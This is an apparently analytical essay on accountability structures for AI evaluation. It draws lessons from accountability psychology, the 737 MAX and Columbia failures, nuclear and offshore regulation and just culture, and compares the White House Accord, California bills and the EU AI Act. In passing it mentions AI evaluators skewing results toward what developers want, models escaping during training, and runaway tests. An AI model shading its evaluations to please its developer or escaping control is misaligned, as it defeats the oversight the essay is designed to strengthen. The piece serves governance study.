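Psychologists have tested whether people decide better when they expect to explain themselves. A review by Aleksovska et al. (2019) covered 266 experiments from 211 studies. The results don't support simply demanding more accountability.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability reduces bias only under fairly narrow conditions, and that it can otherwise have no effect or make bias worse. People think harder and more critically about their own views if they know before making a decision that they will have to justify it, and if they don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, entitled to ask for a justification, and interested in accuracy and in how people reached their answers. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards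 it. If they find out only after making a decision that they must explain it, they tend to defend it.

Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which employees of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. An AI evaluator that answers only to the developer is in a similar position, because it can usually guess which result the developer would prefer. It would probably judge better if it knew from the start that a reader whose preferences were harder to guess would question it.

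Those who hold people to account can judge them by their results or by how they worked. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies mostly favour judging the process. People judged on their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to stick with a failing investment. Judging results worked better for some tasks that needed an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis, and it sometimes led people to look for better methods than the ones they had been given.

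Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage of judging the process carries over fully to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which procedures the assessor approved of, so they had to think about what they could defend. Real organisations have official procedures, and employees can follow a poor one and still avoid criticism. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect by inviting them to explain their thinking in an interview, while some of the other participants only received a bonus for accuracy.

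AI evaluators have little choice but to judge one another mainly on process, because a missed hazard may stay hidden for years. An auditor could therefore confirm that an evaluator completed its checklist, even if the checklist omits the dangerous capability. Tests with planted hazards would help, because auditors could score evaluators on whether they found them.

### How the regulator lost sight of the 737 MAX

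Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added the software because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled.

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who check and approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing about 1,500 people worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough people to repeat their work.

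In its early form, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Some FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but the group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not. That group had agreed, based on the earlier version, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international team of regulators later found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its importance hard to see.

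Boeing's employees also had a conflict of loyalties, since they acted for the regulator but depended on the company for their careers. Congressional investigators obtained an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure. The survey gave Boeing a warning about the arrangement two years before the first crash, though it doesn't show that pressure caused the errors with MCAS.

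The aftermath of the two crashes supports much of Thompson's complaint. Boeing's chief executive lost his job and left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, with the largest share going to its airline customers. Prosecutors tried only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No individual had received a criminal penalty by the time a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in 2025, at the government's request.

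In 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who act for it, let it fine managers who interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of approving each new 737 MAX for flight.

The reforms have held only in part. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had failed to refit four bolts. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision and also criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA responded in January by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build each month, a much more direct sanction than a fine because Boeing lost sales until the regulator was satisfied. The blowout resulted from a production fault, so it is weak evidence of whether the FAA would now notice another change like the one to MCAS. But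 in February an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing's managers still had opportunities to retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA.

### What Columbia changed at NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in the left wing during launch. Engineers who suspected damage asked for pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The investigation board concluded that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe.

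In 1996 NASA put most routine shuttle work under a single contract with United Space Alliance, a company owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin. NASA cut its own staff and inspections, and moved from checking work directly to reviewing information from the contractor. Its safety staff also depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to question. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia gave equal weight to contracting, budget cuts, schedule pressure and years of foam strikes that had done no serious harm.

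The board asked for an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would set technical requirements, decide on every exception to them and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also avoided the weakness that Thompson found in the 11 September report. It had no interest in punishing anyone and promised witnesses confidentiality, but it still described which managers had made which decisions, so it could say precisely what the new authority should control.

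NASA set up the authority in 2005 and changed it the next year, giving much of the work to engineers at its field centres. An early test came in June 2006, when the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam might still come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and took responsibility for the decision. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, though that doesn't prove he was right. The new structure put both senior objections and Griffin's decision on record, although it didn't prevent the launch. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the engineers' worries had never reached that level.

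The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been 68%.

An independent authority can judge only work that someone has examined, and dependence on contractors weakened that examination in another programme too. In December 2019, software errors kept Boeing's Starliner capsule from reaching the space station on an uncrewed test flight. NASA later acknowledged that it had not monitored Boeing's software work closely enough, partly because it knew the company's methods well and had concentrated on a less familiar contractor.

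### Four ways to keep responsibility in one place

**One party stays responsible.** A British nuclear site has a single licence holder, who answers for its safety however many contractors work there. The licence holder can sue a contractor for bad work, but can't escape responsibility to the regulator by blaming the contractor. A similar rule for cyber tests would make the developer answer for anything its model does outside the test, even if a contractor built the environment. The developer would then have a strong reason to do its own check of the internet connection. The rule is less fair when a government institute or a nonprofit designs a test that the developer can't inspect, so partners should agree on who is responsible for each kind of test separately.

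**The buyer can check the work.** Britain's nuclear regulator expects a licence holder to be an "intelligent customer", with enough skilled staff to know what it needs, specify it, supervise the contractor and judge the result. In 1998, inspectors found that the UK Atomic Energy Authority had contracted out so much work at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, that its own technical and managerial staff were too weak to control the site properly.

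The FAA and NASA each remained formally responsible, but had too few people who could see the work well enough. A government that relies on outside evaluators could make the same mistake. The American testing centre has a small budget and would struggle to rerun many evaluators' tests, but it could have a few specialists examine a sample in depth. Developers that use a firm like Irregular also need to be able to examine its tests this way.

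**A named person can stop the work.** Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop an unsafe job, but nobody used it in time. American offshore rules now give that right to everyone on a rig and also require each operator to name a person with final authority over the work. Everyone needs the right because a junior employee may notice the danger first, and naming one person means that person can't assume somebody else will act.

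The named person also needs a deputy. If one person is unreachable 5% of the time, the programme has nobody to stop a runaway test for about 36 hours in a 30-day month. A deputy who is reachable as often, and whose absences are independent of the first person's, would cut this to under two hours. At Trajectory Labs, supervision lapsed in October because a manager was on medical leave.

**An outside body can impose consequences.** The FAA's limit on Boeing's production worked because the agency did not need the company's consent. An outside body without knowledge could use this power badly, and one without independence might never use it. Because the four structures support one another, a programme that adopts only the easiest one gets much less than a quarter of the benefit.

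### The Accord, the American bills and the EU AI Act

Judged by Bovens's questions, current AI arrangements differ most in who can ask for an explanation and what can follow from a bad one.

| Arrangement | Who must explain | Who can question and judge | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system card | The developer, to the public | No particular body | Criticism |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic's staff, by agreement | METR | Published findings |
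| The White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Developers that seek certification | Private certifiers approved by the state | Loss of certification and its legal benefits |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced | AI auditors | A state agency | Complaints on record with the agency |
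| The EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of a model |

In the White House Accord, the companies promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent outsider assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that it also covers a board committee at each company and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. A board committee could provide the named overseers that Thompson wants. But directors answer to shareholders, and the Accord gives no one outside the company the right to punish a broken promise. A company that hired a lenient auditor or ignored a strict one would mainly face embarrassment.

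Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would satisfy a law that required only "an independent evaluation".

Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have begun to consider audits. Whether any such law does more than the Accord depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can demand to see, who receives the full report, and what happens to a developer that fails or refuses an audit. A law that only required developers to hire an auditor and publish a summary would still let them choose the auditor and decide what follows a failure or refusal.

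SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have given them a reason to accept outside checks voluntarily, but it would also have reduced their liability, and liability is itself a form of accountability. If developers could choose among several certifiers, the certifiers would have had the same reason to be lenient as the credit-rating agencies had. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval from a poor certifier would have helped only if the state had people able to recognise one.

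AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Few of the other proposals would make auditors accountable to anyone. The bill would not have required developers to hire an auditor, so it would have been most useful alongside a law that did.

The EU AI Act comes closest to having all four structures. The company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market remains responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, whichever evaluators it uses. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

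These powers are new, and the Commission will need the skill to use them. Its contracts for technical help could strengthen the AI Office or make it dependent, much as NASA came to depend on its contractor. The Office will be dependent if its own staff cannot tell a good evaluation from a poor one. The Act's reach is also less clear for a model that escapes during training, months before anybody in Europe can buy it. Several of the incidents of 2026 involved models that were not yet on sale.

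### Blame, silence and just culture

Every structure described so far could make a programme less safe if people respond by hiding their mistakes. An engineer who expects to lose her job over an open internet connection may close it and tell nobody, and the contractor's other customers then keep running tests with the same fault. This is a serious objection because partners usually depend on the person who made an error to report it, which is why aviation has confidential reporting.

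Blame also tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident, but punishing that person does not change a design that contributed to it. Dobbe describes a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla driver. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry, and stressed that drivers must stay attentive. Federal investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that Tesla's design had allowed the Tesla driver to rely too much on the system and stop paying attention for long periods.

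Safety specialists have answered the objection with the idea of a just culture, which the psychologist James Reason made widely known in the 1990s. An organisation with a just culture does not punish people for honest mistakes, but it does punish gross negligence, deliberate violations and sabotage. One test of an honest mistake is whether a competent colleague with the same training could easily have made it in the same situation. If so, punishing the person will not prevent a repetition, because the next person will probably make the mistake too.

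Denmark offers good evidence that people report more errors when they are protected from punishment. Until 2001 its air traffic controllers could be punished for errors they reported, and they reported about 15 a year. Parliament then passed a law that protected them and kept their reports confidential, and they filed more than 900 in the first year. Errors can't have become 60 times as common in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from events the controllers would previously have kept to themselves. The figures don't show how many accidents the extra reports prevented.

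It is difficult to decide who should judge whether a failure was an honest mistake or negligence. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, argues that who draws the line matters more than where it is, since managers who judge their own staff may find it convenient to blame negligence for a failure caused by understaffing. The temptation is greater in a multi-partner programme because each company can try to blame the other. An independent reviewer who has seen both companies' records is therefore better placed to decide than either partner.

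Just culture protects people more than companies. A controller who misreads a screen has no time to weigh the consequences, but a company that skips a connection test to save money, or waits a month to tell a victim, has usually had time to think. An AI programme could protect the employee who reports an open connection and still fine the company for hiding it. The fine should depend mainly on how promptly and fully the company disclosed the fault, so that a company always pays less if it reports a fault than if it stays silent.

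Investigators can protect people who report problems and still identify who made the decisions. The *Columbia* board promised its witnesses confidentiality and still explained who had turned down the requests for pictures. Partners in an AI test could agree before they begin that a reviewer may interview anyone in confidence, that staff who report their own mistakes will keep their jobs, and that the reviewer will publish which office made each important decision and what it knew at the time.
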